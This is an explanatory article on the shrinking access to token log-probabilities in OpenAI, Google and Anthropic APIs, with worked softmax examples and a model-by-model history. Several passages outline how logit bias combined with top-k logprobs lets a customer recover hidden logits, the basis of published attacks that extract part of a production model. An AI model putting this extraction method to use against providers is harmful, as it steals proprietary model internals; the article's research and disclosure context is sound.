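# The shrinking access to token probabilities in commercial language model APIs

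## What a language model API can return about its predictions

A language model API is a service through which a customer's program sends text to a model on a provider's computers and gets text back, usually for a fee that depends on the amount of text. To produce each piece of the reply, the model computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next, and the surrounding software selects one. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other providers have at various times given customers some of these probabilities, very few, or none. Access has generally shrunk since the early 2020s, though not steadily, and the companies have seldom explained their choices. The probabilities matter to developers who want to know how far to trust an answer, researchers who measure what a model has learned, and anyone trying to find out what a company keeps secret about its model.

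### From a prompt to a token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary is the set of tokens it can use. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens for Meta's LLaMA models and about 100,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4.

The prompt is split into tokens, which pass through the layers of a neural network. The output at the last position is a list of numbers called the hidden vector, and its length is the model's hidden dimension (4,096 to 8,192 in the LLaMA models). The model multiplies this vector by its last weight matrix, the embedding projection matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one raw score per token, called its logit. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) calls the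 same matrix the "softmax matrix", and lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) call the layer that applies it the "unembedding" layer. The hidden vector has a few thousand numbers, while there are tens of thousands of logits, a difference that both 2024 papers exploited.

Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one. If token *i* has logit *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

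$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the prompt is "The sky is" and, to keep the arithmetic small, only four tokens can follow: "blue", "clear", "grey" and "green", with logits 2, 1, 0 and −1. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718, 1 and 0.368, which add up to 11.475. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032.

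APIs usually report the natural logarithm of the probability, called the logprob. For the four tokens, the logprobs are −0.440, −1.440, −2.440 and −3.440. A logprob of zero means certainty, and lower values mean less likely tokens. Logarithms are convenient because they turn the probability of a whole sequence, which is a product of many small numbers, into a sum.

The software then draws one token. In the simplest case it draws at random according to the probabilities, so "blue" comes out about 64 times in 100. Customers can often adjust the draw. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the example's logits become 4, 2, 0 and −2, and the probability of "blue" rises to about 0.865. A setting named top_p limits the draw to the most likely tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability. The software adds the drawn token to the prompt and repeats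 the calculation for the next one. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that the method of drawing is separate from the distribution the model computes, so generated text reflects both.

### From all logits down to text alone

An API could return results from any of several stages of this calculation. The table shows what a customer would get from each for the example prompt if "clear" were drawn.

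| What the API returns | What the customer receives |
|---|---|
| All logits | 2, 1, 0, −1 |
| All logprobs | −0.440, −1.440, −2.440, −3.440 |
| Top-k logprobs, with k = 2 | "blue" −0.440, "clear" −1.440 |
| Logprob of the sampled token | "clear" −1.440 |
| Text only | "clear" |

The second row keeps almost all the information in the first. Logits of 102, 101, 100 and 99 would give the same probabilities as 2, 1, 0 and −1, because the extra factor of *e*<sup>100</sup> appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Logprobs therefore determine the logits only up to a shared constant. In the example, adding 2.440, the logarithm of 11.475, to every logprob recovers the original logits, but this constant differs from prompt to prompt and can't be calculated from the logprobs. The differences between tokens' logits are preserved. Finlayson and colleagues avoid needing the constant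 by subtracting the average logprob from each entry, which here gives 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, the original logits shifted to have a mean of zero.

The big loss of information comes in the third row, because top-k logprobs cover only the *k* most likely tokens at a position. With *k* = 2, the customer can work out that the remaining tokens share a probability of 0.119, but not how it is divided among them. In a real vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a top-5 list omits the probabilities of 99,995. The top few tokens often carry nearly all the probability, so a customer who wants to measure the model's confidence in its answer loses almost nothing, but one who wants the probability of a particular unlikely word may not get it at all.

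If the API returns only the sampled token's logprob, the customer can't see how likely the other tokens were. A logprob of −1.440 means a probability of 0.237, which could belong to the most likely token among many unlikely ones or, as here, to a distant second. A token with a probability above one half must be the most likely. OpenAI's older interface returns both kinds of output. According to its reference page, *Create completion*, the response lists up to five of the most likely tokens and always adds the sampled one, so a list can have six entries.

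When an API returns only text, each request gives the customer a single sample from the model's output distribution. The customer can still estimate probabilities by sending the same prompt many times and counting the results, provided the API uses plain random sampling. In a thousand requests, "green" would appear around 32 times. But a token with a probability of one in a million would take about a million requests to appear once, and each request costs money. Asking the model to state its probabilities in words is cheaper but less reliable. Michaelov and colleagues note that nothing guarantees that the figure a model writes is related to the one in its output distribution.

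In 2024, Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that returned the full logit vector. They used a hypothetical one to develop and explain an attack before adapting it to existing services. Finlayson and colleagues also observed that most APIs do not return full outputs. They guessed that this is because the outputs are large and expensive to send, and perhaps also because providers want to prevent abuse. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the logprobs behind a 500-token answer come to 50 million numbers, or about 200 megabytes at four bytes each. That size is a fair reason not to return every logprob, but it is no reason to withhold the top five or twenty for each token. The history of access is therefore mostly about top-k lists and two request options that let customers get more out of them.

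### Scoring text the customer supplies

An API can also return prompt logprobs, which are logprobs for the tokens in the prompt rather than the tokens the model generates. The network produces a hidden vector at every position of the text it processes, so as it reads a prompt, it also computes how probable each token was, given the tokens before it. Prompt logprobs require little extra calculation because a single pass over the text yields all of them (except for the first token, which has nothing before it).

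Logprobs of generated tokens cover only what the model was likely to write, while prompt logprobs cover any text the customer chooses, including text the model would almost never produce by itself.

OpenAI's Completions API, which continues the text it receives, has an echo option that returns the prompt together with the output. When a request combined echo with logprobs, the API once returned logprobs for both. A customer could also set the number of new tokens to zero, so that the model generated nothing and the API only scored the prompt. According to an error message quoted in *Getting log probability of the sentence*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, such a request had to set the logprobs parameter, and a value of 0 was enough "to see the probabilities of each token you submitted". Higher values added the alternatives at each position.

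If a customer submits the text "The sky is grey today" with echo and zero new tokens, the API returns a logprob of −2.440 for "grey", even though "blue" was much more probable. If "today" has a logprob of −0.5 after "The sky is grey", the ending "grey today" has a total logprob of −2.940, which is a probability of about 0.053. The customer can compare this total with the total for "blue today" or any other ending. NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities*, a guide to testing models, uses this procedure for multiple-choice questions. The tester submits the question joined to each possible answer, separates the returned question tokens from the answer tokens, adds up the logprobs of the answer tokens, and takes the answer with the highest sum as the model's choice. Because each extra token can only lower the sum, people who compare texts of unequal length often use the average logprob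 per token instead.

Without prompt logprobs, a customer can submit "The", then "The sky", then "The sky is", and look each time for the next word of the text in the top-k list. This takes one request per token and fails at the first token that is not on the list. According to Carlini and colleagues, OpenAI stopped allowing echo and logprobs to be used together in 2023 but left each available separately. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* specifies that the logprobs option in its Chat Completions interface, which is built for conversations, covers only output tokens. Several kinds of research that depended on scoring a given text had to move to other models.

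### Changing the scores before the draw

The second option is logit bias, a request parameter that adds a number to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100. According to OpenAI, a bias between −1 and 1 should make a token somewhat less or more likely, while −100 should ban it and 100 should force its selection. Carlini and colleagues reported a limit of 300 biased tokens per request at the time of their work.

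Adding 3 to the logit of "green" in the example changes the logits to 2, 1, 0 and 2, and their exponentials sum to 18.496. The probabilities become 0.399 for "blue", 0.147 for "clear", 0.054 for "grey" and 0.399 for "green". "Green" was the least likely token and is now as likely as "blue", which was the most likely. The other three tokens lose probability even though their logits are unchanged, because the four probabilities must still sum to one. The ratio between the probabilities of any two tokens without a bias stays the same, so "blue" is still 2.718 times as likely as "clear".

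If the API reports logprobs after applying the bias, as OpenAI's did when Carlini and colleagues studied it, the change lets a customer with a top-2 list learn the logprob of another token. The list showed "blue" and "clear" before the change and shows "blue" and "green" after it. Since the customer knows the size of the bias, they can calculate the original logprob of "green" by subtraction. Repeating this enough times recovers the full set of logits up to the constant.

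*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) used a version of this for a harmless purpose, to get the logprobs of particular candidate answers. For Google's LaMDA, PaLM and Flan-PaLM models, a scoring API accepted up to four tokens and returned their logprobs. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 offered no such request, so the study gave every candidate a bias of 100, which all but guaranteed that the candidates would appear in the output, and limited the answer to one token. When the reported logprobs include the bias, this second method preserves the ratio between the candidates' probabilities, but their original total can't be recovered unless an unbiased token is also reported for comparison. For example, if "clear" and "green" together originally held 27 percent of the probability and both receive a bias of 100, their reported probabilities become 0.881 and 0.119,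 which add up to 1.

### What ordinary customers do with the numbers

Most commercial uses need far less than the full distribution. Classification is the standard example. OpenAI's developer guide *Using logprobs* (2023) sorts news headlines into four categories and takes the category's probability from the first output token. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, "Art" received 97.23 percent and "Sports" 1.39 percent. A developer can automatically accept labels whose probability is above some threshold and send the rest to a person. Dong (2025), a Google employee, suggests in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* flagging an answer for review when the gap between the two highest logprobs is small.

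A high probability does not guarantee a correct answer. In another example from OpenAI's guide, the model had to judge whether an article about the mathematician Ada Lovelace contained enough information to answer certain questions. The article only partly covered two of the questions, and the model answered "False" to one with 99.14 percent probability and "True" to the other with 99.59 percent. The guide concludes that developers should check their thresholds on their own task before relying on them.

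Developers can test whether logprobs separate right answers from wrong ones. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) did so for a small open model with about two billion parameters in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*. They scored each answer by the average logprob of its tokens and measured how often a correct answer outranked a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.80, but it fell to 0.64 when they averaged over the entire output, including formatting. Asking the model to write down its own confidence did little better than chance, and the self-reported scores took only eight distinct values across 10,705 answers. Separate classifiers that saw only the text also reached 0.80, which suggests that developers can sometimes do this without logprobs. However, those classifiers needed thousands of graded answers for training, while the logprob score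 needed none. Nearly all the test questions came from one dataset.

Constrained output, the third common use, depends least on disclosure because it does not require the API to return any probabilities. A developer who needs one of three labels can ban or favour tokens through logit bias, or supply a schema, a formal description of the permitted answer, which the provider enforces on its own servers. When the API does return logprobs, they work well with a schema. In Dong's example, the schema allows only "Positive", "Negative" or "Neutral" as the verdict on a lukewarm restaurant review, and the logprob of −0.0214 for "Neutral" translates directly into a confidence of about 98 percent in that label.

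## OpenAI: from scoring any prompt to five log-probabilities on some models

OpenAI restricted logprobs for prompts and for generated text at different times. It ended prompt logprobs on its instruction-following models around the end of 2023, and in 2026 it retired its last base models, which had still provided them. It added logprobs for generated text to its chat models in December 2023, withheld them from its first reasoning models, and then allowed them on some later models if the customer switched reasoning off. Its documentation gives dates for most of these changes but reasons for very few.

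### Scoring text with the GPT-3 models

OpenAI opened its first API in 2020 with the GPT-3 models. Customers used them through the Completions API, where they could score any text with the echo and logprobs parameters. *Possible bug?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, contains a complete example from text-davinci-003, one of the last models in the davinci line. The developer submitted the sentence "Is this a bug?" with echo switched on, zero new tokens and logprobs set to 0. The API returned an empty value for the first token and logprobs of about −4.275, −1.375, −3.629 and −0.977 for the other four. These add up to −10.256, so the model gave "this a bug?" a probability of about one in 28,000 after the word "Is".

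A second, identical request gave a total of −10.252, a probability about 0.4 percent higher. The developer had expected the same numbers. Another user sent ten identical requests to the smaller babbage model. The first returned one pair of values, and the other nine returned a slightly different pair. The user guessed that OpenAI was distributing requests among several slightly different copies of the model. Variation this small rarely changes which of two texts scores higher, so the method still worked for most purposes.

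In *LLM 0.11*, a September 2023 release note for a command-line tool, Willison described up to five alternatives per token and called them the most interesting feature of completion models. The cap may have been 100 in the early GPT-3 years, but this is unconfirmed because OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) only goes back to 6 October 2023. The cap of five mattered less while echo scoring worked, because customers could score an unlisted word directly.

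### A chat interface without logprobs

The chat API that OpenAI released in March 2023 had no logprobs option. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were available only through that API, so customers who moved to the newer models lost access to logprobs for both prompts and outputs.

In another forum thread, *Is logprobs being deprecated*, developers asked for logprobs to be restored. The first poster wanted to generate several answers under one prompt and rank them by their probability under a different prompt. Another user pointed out that software for probability distributions normally has one function for drawing samples and another for evaluating existing samples. The chat API had only the first. A third user wanted to run FLARE, a method in which a model looks up documents when its draft contains improbable words. FLARE needs only the logprobs of text the model has just generated, whereas the first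 two users needed to score text they already had.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced that it would focus on chat and label the Completions API, the interface that could do both, "legacy". The API would remain accessible, but OpenAI had no plans to release new models publicly through it. On 4 January 2024, two base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, would replace the API's original GPT-3 base models, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would replace text-davinci-003 and several other instruction-following models.

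### The end of echo scoring in October 2023

Gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was new when Willison wrote about it on 19 September 2023. Within weeks, OpenAI stopped returning prompt logprobs for it.

The evidence for the date is thin. Carlini and colleagues give only the year, and the month comes from a developer on the forum, who also reported that the base models kept the feature. OpenAI's changelog for October 2023 lists changes to fine-tuning, embeddings and moderation, but none to echo. The omission is weak evidence against the date, because the changelog also omits a change OpenAI made to its handling of logprobs in March 2024, after researchers had recovered the last layer of some of its models. For that month it lists only additions to the Assistants API.

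OpenAI gave no reason for the change in the changelog. Researchers disclosed the attack on the last layer in December 2023, about two months after echo scoring ended, so the disclosure cannot have caused the change. The attack also relied on logit bias and top-k logprobs, which both remained available, so removing echo would have been an odd way to stop it. OpenAI could have had some other security concern in October, but no public statement supports that.

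The loss became more serious in January 2024, when OpenAI replaced its older models. A customer who had scored text with text-davinci-003 had to move to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which no longer allowed scoring, or to a base model. OpenAI's *babbage-002* describes the base models as able to generate language or code but not trained to follow instructions. Babbage-002 had a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, and OpenAI advised most customers to use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 instead. From then on, researchers could measure a given text's probability only under old, relatively weak OpenAI models, not the ones most people used.

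### Logprobs come to the chat models

On 15 December 2023, OpenAI added the logprobs parameter to the Chat Completions API, which turns on log-probabilities, and top_logprobs, which sets the number of alternatives returned for each token. This increased access by letting customers see token probabilities from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chat models for the first time. On some later models, they could request 20 alternatives per token, four times the limit of the older interface.

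In October 2023, OpenAI stopped scoring prompts on one model, but about ten weeks later it gave output logprobs to customers of its most popular models. This timing also makes it hard to describe its policy in late 2023 as a general move to restrict logprobs. If the company had already decided that top-k logprobs were too dangerous to publish, it probably wouldn't have added them to its main product.

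The forum thread ended with news of the release. The new option covered generated tokens, so it suited the user who wanted FLARE, but it didn't help the first poster, who needed to score existing answers under another prompt.

### Reasoning models and the "none" setting

Access shrank again with reasoning models, which generate hidden reasoning tokens before writing the answer that the customer sees. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and the full version that December. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026), a study of how well models grade texts, reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return logprobs for up to 20 alternatives, o1 and GPT-5 return none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return up to five, depending on configuration.

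Hsiao concludes that access to log-probabilities at OpenAI has narrowed over time. The newest models do offer less than GPT-4o, but the decline has not been steady. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, four months after o1, and still returned 20 alternatives. Access depends more closely on whether a model reasons before it answers, which o1 and GPT-5 always do and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 do not.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had four levels of reasoning effort. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which also covers earlier models, lists them as minimal, low, medium and high. Even the lowest level kept some reasoning. With GPT-5.1, in November 2025, OpenAI added a setting called "none" and made it the default, so the model answered directly unless the customer asked for more reasoning. Logprobs returned with this setting, after about three months in which the newest flagship had not offered them.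 OpenAI did not announce this as a feature, but users who requested logprobs received them.

An error message supports the connection between reasoning models and the loss of log-probabilities. According to a user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a forum thread active until at least March 2026, the expected response from GPT-5 models was the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." The message gives no reason for the restriction.

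OpenAI may withhold these logprobs because they would be misleading, though this is an inference and OpenAI has not given this reason. Once a model has reasoned its way to "42", that token may have a probability close to one, even if another run would have reached "41". A developer who read the logprob as the model's confidence in its answer would then trust the answer too much. But the model still has to compute probabilities to draw each visible token, so OpenAI could return the numbers with a warning.

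### A limit of five, or a fault?

Hsiao's figure of five for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 looks like a reduction from 20, and Hsiao treats it as one. OpenAI's changelog entries for the two models, from December 2025 and March 2026, list no such limit. Users' tests also leave it unclear what the limit was, or whether there was one.

The tests used the Responses API, which OpenAI introduced in March 2025 for agents and tools. Customers request logprobs through its "include" field and set the number of alternatives with top_logprobs. The user who started the thread requested logprobs from GPT-5.2 with reasoning effort set to "none". The request had worked until a few days earlier but now produced a server error, while GPT-5.1 still worked.

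A second user could not reproduce that failure but found another. With the include field alone, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 all returned logprobs, and all four accepted a request for one alternative. GPT-5.1 worked with up to five alternatives, but the other three models failed when asked for two. A third user then reported that GPT-5.4 worked with 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini failed with the same number.

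These results do not fit a cap of five, which should allow requests for two to five alternatives and reject a request for 20. On GPT-5.4, a request for two failed at one time and a request for 20 succeeded at another. The failing requests also returned advice to try again and code 500, which web services use for faults on their own side. When OpenAI deliberately refuses logprobs, users expect code 400 or 403 and a message naming the problem. One tester complained that OpenAI should either return a proper refusal or make the parameter work.

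The most likely explanation is that part of the service was faulty in early 2026 and that OpenAI fixed at least some of it. Hsiao's figure of five log-probabilities may reflect what worked during the study or a limit OpenAI applied at the time. The dependence on configuration is much better supported than that figure. It is consistent with the tests, which used "none" or an equivalent default, and with the rule OpenAI later documented.

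Customers have little help telling these cases apart. In *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, a user complained that OpenAI's API reference did not specify which models accept which parameters. The user also noticed that when a request left out reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 accepted a temperature setting but GPT-5.5 did not, because the default had changed to medium effort. OpenAI applies the same condition to logprobs as to temperature, so a developer who upgraded without changing their code could lose logprobs too, even though GPT-5.5 still accepts a reasoning effort of "none".

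### From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2

In its migration instructions for the GPT-6 family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove logprobs, top_logprobs, temperature and top_p whenever reasoning effort is anything other than "none". GPT-6.1 Sol does not accept "none", so under this rule no request to it can include logprobs.

GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model at its release on 3 September 2026, returns no logprobs. OpenAI's changelog lists this among the changes that customers should consider before switching. OpenAI says the two GPT-6.2 models, released on 17 November, also reject "none". If the GPT-6 rule carries over to them, as seems likely, they return no logprobs either.

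It is less certain whether GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 can return logprobs. Both accept "none", but OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.6 discusses the setting only as a way to get faster answers and does not mention logprobs. Both models probably follow the same rule as the models before and after them. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and, according to OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Terra also accept "none". The rule implies that they can return logprobs in that mode, but does not specify how many alternatives.

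| Model | Released | Reasoning can be off | Logprobs for generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | always off | up to 20 (Hsiao) |
| o1 | December 2024 | no | none (Hsiao) |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | always off | up to 20 (Hsiao) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | no | none (Hsiao) |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | yes | up to 5 in a user's test |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | yes | up to 5, depending on configuration (Hsiao) |
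| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | yes | up to 5 (Hsiao), but 20 in one user's test |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 | April and July 2026 | yes | probably, with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | no | none, stated by OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | yes | implied by OpenAI's rule, with reasoning off |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | no | none under OpenAI's rule |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | October 2026 | yes | implied by OpenAI's rule, with reasoning off |
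| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | no | none if the same rule applies |

By late November 2026, OpenAI's best models returned no logprobs, though several of its cheaper or older ones probably still did. Even those logprobs come from a model answering without reasoning. A developer who uses GPT-5.6 at medium reasoning effort can request logprobs only by setting the effort to "none", and the model may then give different answers. This may not matter much for sorting headlines into categories, but the logprobs are a poor substitute for anyone who wants to know how certain the reasoning model is about a difficult problem.

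OpenAI has not published a reason for withholding logprobs from models while they are reasoning. Secrecy does not easily explain the whole rule, because it also removes temperature and top_p, which don't report probabilities to the customer. OpenAI may have decided to run reasoning models with fixed sampling settings and drop the related options together. It cites "safeguards against distillation" only to explain why the API discards a model's stored reasoning in cases such as a customer switching model families or organisations, so applying that motive to logprobs is a guess.

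It is also unclear whether the Responses API accepts logit bias. OpenAI now directs customers towards this API and requires it for calling tools with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Its GPT-6 migration instructions list the sampling options that customers must remove but do not mention logit bias. That does not prove that the API rejects it, since the user who complained about the API reference found that the API accepted two other undocumented sampling parameters, frequency_penalty and presence_penalty. If the API does reject logit bias, customers can't use it there to bring an unlisted token into a top-k list.

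### Access lost through retirement

OpenAI also reduced access by shutting down the models that offered it. On 26 September 2025, it announced in its *Deprecations* that the base models babbage-002 and davinci-002, along with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, would close on 28 September 2026. By 18 November 2026, OpenAI no longer listed them among upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that they closed as planned. If the two base models kept prompt logprobs to the end, OpenAI stopped offering them to the public altogether on 28 September. Customers who had trained their own versions of the base models had until 23 October.

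This time OpenAI gave a reason. It said that it wanted to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model, and that usage of the listed models was declining. That is plausible for two base models from 2023 that OpenAI had advised most customers not to use, but it does not explain why no newer model took over prompt scoring. OpenAI recommended GPT-5.4 mini or GPT-5 mini as replacements, and neither can score text that the customer supplies.

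Few people publicly protested the loss of logprobs. In April 2026, OpenAI emailed customers about a larger group of closures, which included the customer-trained versions of the base models, and gave much the same reason. Users replying in *Deprecation notice*, a forum thread that reproduced the email, called the list ridiculous and the reason inadequate. They objected to losing models they had spent a long time adapting, and a text-to-speech model that worked better than its successor. Nobody in the thread mentioned logprobs, which fits OpenAI's claim that few people still used the old models, although researchers who needed prompt scoring may already have moved elsewhere.

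The same process is about to remove the models with the most generous confirmed top-k access. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months later, on 14 January 2027. Its stated policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, and it cited neither reason in the announcement. OpenAI will also shut down GPT-5.1, the model with which it restored logprobs in 2025, on 1 April 2027.

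OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna to customers of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They can set Luna's reasoning to "none", which should let them keep some logprobs. OpenAI has not specified in its GPT-6 guide how many alternatives Luna will return, and Hsiao's list ends with GPT-5.4. A developer whose software depends on 20 alternatives per token will have to test Luna before January.

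## Google, Anthropic and other providers: access withdrawn, never offered or kept

Customers who lose logprobs at OpenAI can't get them by switching to Google's Gemini 3 models or Anthropic's Claude. Google introduced logprobs for Gemini in 2024, promoted them in 2025 and withdrew them from the Gemini 3 models in 2026. Anthropic has never offered them for Claude. Several other companies still returned logprobs in 2025, mostly for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

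### A preview with a daily quota

Google sells access to Gemini through Vertex AI, a part of Google Cloud aimed at businesses, and through the Gemini Developer API, which needs little more than an API key. The two services have not always offered the same options for the same model, which probably explains some of the contradictory reports from users.

Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* date the public preview of logprobs to 24 September 2024, the day Google also released new versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer wanted confidence scores for particular entries in long structured answers, but the examples they had found gave only an average logprob for the whole output. An average can hide an uncertain entry. If 99 tokens in an answer are certain and one has a probability of 10 percent,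 the average logprob is −0.023, the same as if every token had a probability of about 98 percent.

The new Gemini 1.5 Flash accepted only three of the developer's requests for individual logprobs. The API then returned an error saying that the developer had reached the daily maximum for requests with logprobs and should remove the option or try again tomorrow. Another user got logprobs from Gemini 2.0 Flash through OpenAI's software library but soon had quota problems too. A third tried four Gemini models, including the same version of 1.5 Flash, and was told that none of them supported logprobs. According to another post in *Get logprobs at output token level*, the Developer API also rejected requests for logprobs from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

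Google may have set the quota to limit the load from an unfinished feature or to stop customers from collecting probabilities in bulk. The error message fits either explanation. Three requests a day were enough to try the feature but not to build anything on it.

The quota seems to have lasted until at least May 2025. One user posted a Vertex AI script in *Get logprobs at output token level* with a comment that it could return logprobs "once per day". The output, dated 7 May 2025, came from a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The API returned a logprob for each of the nine tokens in the reply, "Hello! How can I help you today?", but none for the 245 hidden reasoning tokens the model generated before it.

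Google returned logprobs for answers that followed hidden reasoning, which OpenAI refuses to do. Reasoning is therefore unlikely to be a technical obstacle to returning them, and Google's move to reasoning models can't alone explain why it later withdrew them.

The same output includes a misleading average. The nine logprobs average −0.0016, so the model was almost certain of every word in its greeting, but the API reported an average of −7.31. Google may have added up the logprobs of all 254 tokens, including the hidden ones, and divided the total by nine, the number of visible tokens. This is a guess, but it would imply an average of about −0.26 per token, which is plausible for reasoning text. A developer who relied on the reported average would have wrongly concluded that the model was very unsure of its greeting.

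### A few months of wide access in 2025

On 9 June 2025, Google moved logprobs on Vertex AI from preview to general availability. The release note does not mention the quota. One user, who had followed the feature for almost a year, later recalled that it had worked on both of Google's services for a few months in 2025.

Dong's post on Google's developer blog followed on 16 July. Customers could request between 1 and 20 alternatives per token, the same maximum as GPT-4o. Besides classification, Dong suggested using logprobs for autocomplete. A program resends the text each time the user adds a word, then displays the most likely next tokens. The suggestions for "The best thing about living in Toronto is the" included "diversity" and "food".

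Dong also proposed a check for systems that look up documents before answering. The program averages the logprobs of the answer's tokens and treats a higher average as a sign that the documents support the answer. In a demonstration with a fictional set of documents, the average was highest when the system had found the right material. The result is encouraging, but the average can also be high when the model learned the answer in training and the documents don't mention it.

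The post overstated what customers received when it introduced the feature with the claim that "The model's reasoning is no longer a black box." A logprob shows how strongly the model favoured a token but not why, and the output from May covered none of the 245 tokens in which the model had done its reasoning. Still, the post shows that Google was encouraging developers to build products around logprobs in July 2025.

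Google also knew about the security problem by then. It had changed its API after researchers disclosed their attack on the last layer in late 2023, and it introduced logprobs for Gemini about nine months after the disclosure. The attack may have influenced the feature's design, but it did not stop Google from offering it.

### The Developer API drops Gemini 2.5

Wide access ended in late October 2025. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, a developer reported that a request to Gemini 2.5 Flash had worked the day before but now failed, although the code was unchanged. Others had the same problem, and one dated it to 24 October. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite still returned logprobs, so the change affected the newer models first.

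Nobody in the thread had found an announcement. The user with almost a year's experience called access "very, very inconsistent" and complained that it had moved back and forth between the two services while the software library also changed. Another user then tried Gemini 2.5 Pro through Vertex AI and received logprobs without difficulty.

The model could evidently still provide token probabilities, so Google was choosing which customers received them. Vertex AI requires a Google Cloud project, which may make it easier for Google to identify customers and deal with misuse. Google may also have wanted to reserve the feature for businesses. Both explanations are inferences from the difference between the services.

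### Gemini 3 had logprobs before it lost them

Hsiao lists logprobs for up to 20 alternative tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, or Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026. The main text places the withdrawal of logprobs at 3.1 Pro, but the supplement places it at 3.0, which would mean that no Gemini 3 model ever returned them.

A developer's report in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* contradicts that. The developer had been requesting five alternatives per token from the preview versions of both models on Vertex AI "without issue", until one day requests to both models began to fail with the message that logprobs were "not supported for this model". A second user confirmed that the feature had stopped working for them the same day.

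The developer's account is more convincing on this point because it includes the code, the model names and the exact error, and a second user agreed. Hsiao's table is probably correct for the period after the change. Hsiao's experiments used Gemini 3.1 Pro but not 3.0, so the entry for the older model may not come from a test. The two sources are compatible if Google released both models with logprobs on Vertex AI and later disabled logprobs for both at once.

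The forum posts do not give a date, but the change must have come between 19 February 2026, when the preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro began, and August, when another user asked about it. Google Cloud's release notes up to 26 May list the preview and the general release but no withdrawal. Google either made the change without noting it there or made it after 26 May.

One user in the thread hoped the error meant that the models were about to leave preview and that logprobs would return. The user added that Gemini 2.5 had just stopped returning them too. This change was probably temporary or limited to some customers, because Gemini 2.5 Flash was returning logprobs in August.

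### "Working as intended"

J_Kvt made that August report in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, after testing both models on both of Google's services and receiving no logprobs from either service. J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug or a deliberate decision, and whether the feature would return. Someone, apparently from Google's forum staff, replied that the behaviour was "currently WAI" ("working as intended") and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models".

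If the reply came from Google, it settles the question of intent. The words "no longer" also fit the developer's account that Gemini 3 models had once returned logprobs. The reply did not give a reason or answer the question about the future, though "currently" leaves some room for a return. Read literally, the reply covers every model in the 3 series, including the later Gemini 3.8 Flash, but not Gemini 4, whose support for logprobs is unconfirmed.

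| Model | Hsiao's table | Users' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | up to 20 alternatives | available on Vertex AI in October 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | none | available on Vertex AI until some time in 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | none | available on Vertex AI until the same day |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | not listed | none in August 2026 |
| All Claude models | none | no reports |

Changes to Google's documentation also suggest a deliberate removal. Under advanced parameters, Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* explained how to request 1 to 20 candidates per token. A Japanese version of the page, *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, is evidently newer because one of its examples uses Gemini 3.5 Flash. It lists only one advanced parameter, the seed, which makes repeated requests more likely to produce the same answer. The introduction to the advanced parameters still mentions ones that return more information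 about tokens, but the page lists none.

Google came closer to giving a reason when discussing its newer Interactions API. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, LossFunctionary noted that the new interface had no logprobs option, although the older one did when used through Vertex AI. Google again replied that this was "working as intended", explaining that it had simplified the interface by removing "candidates" so that developers could get the single best answer directly.

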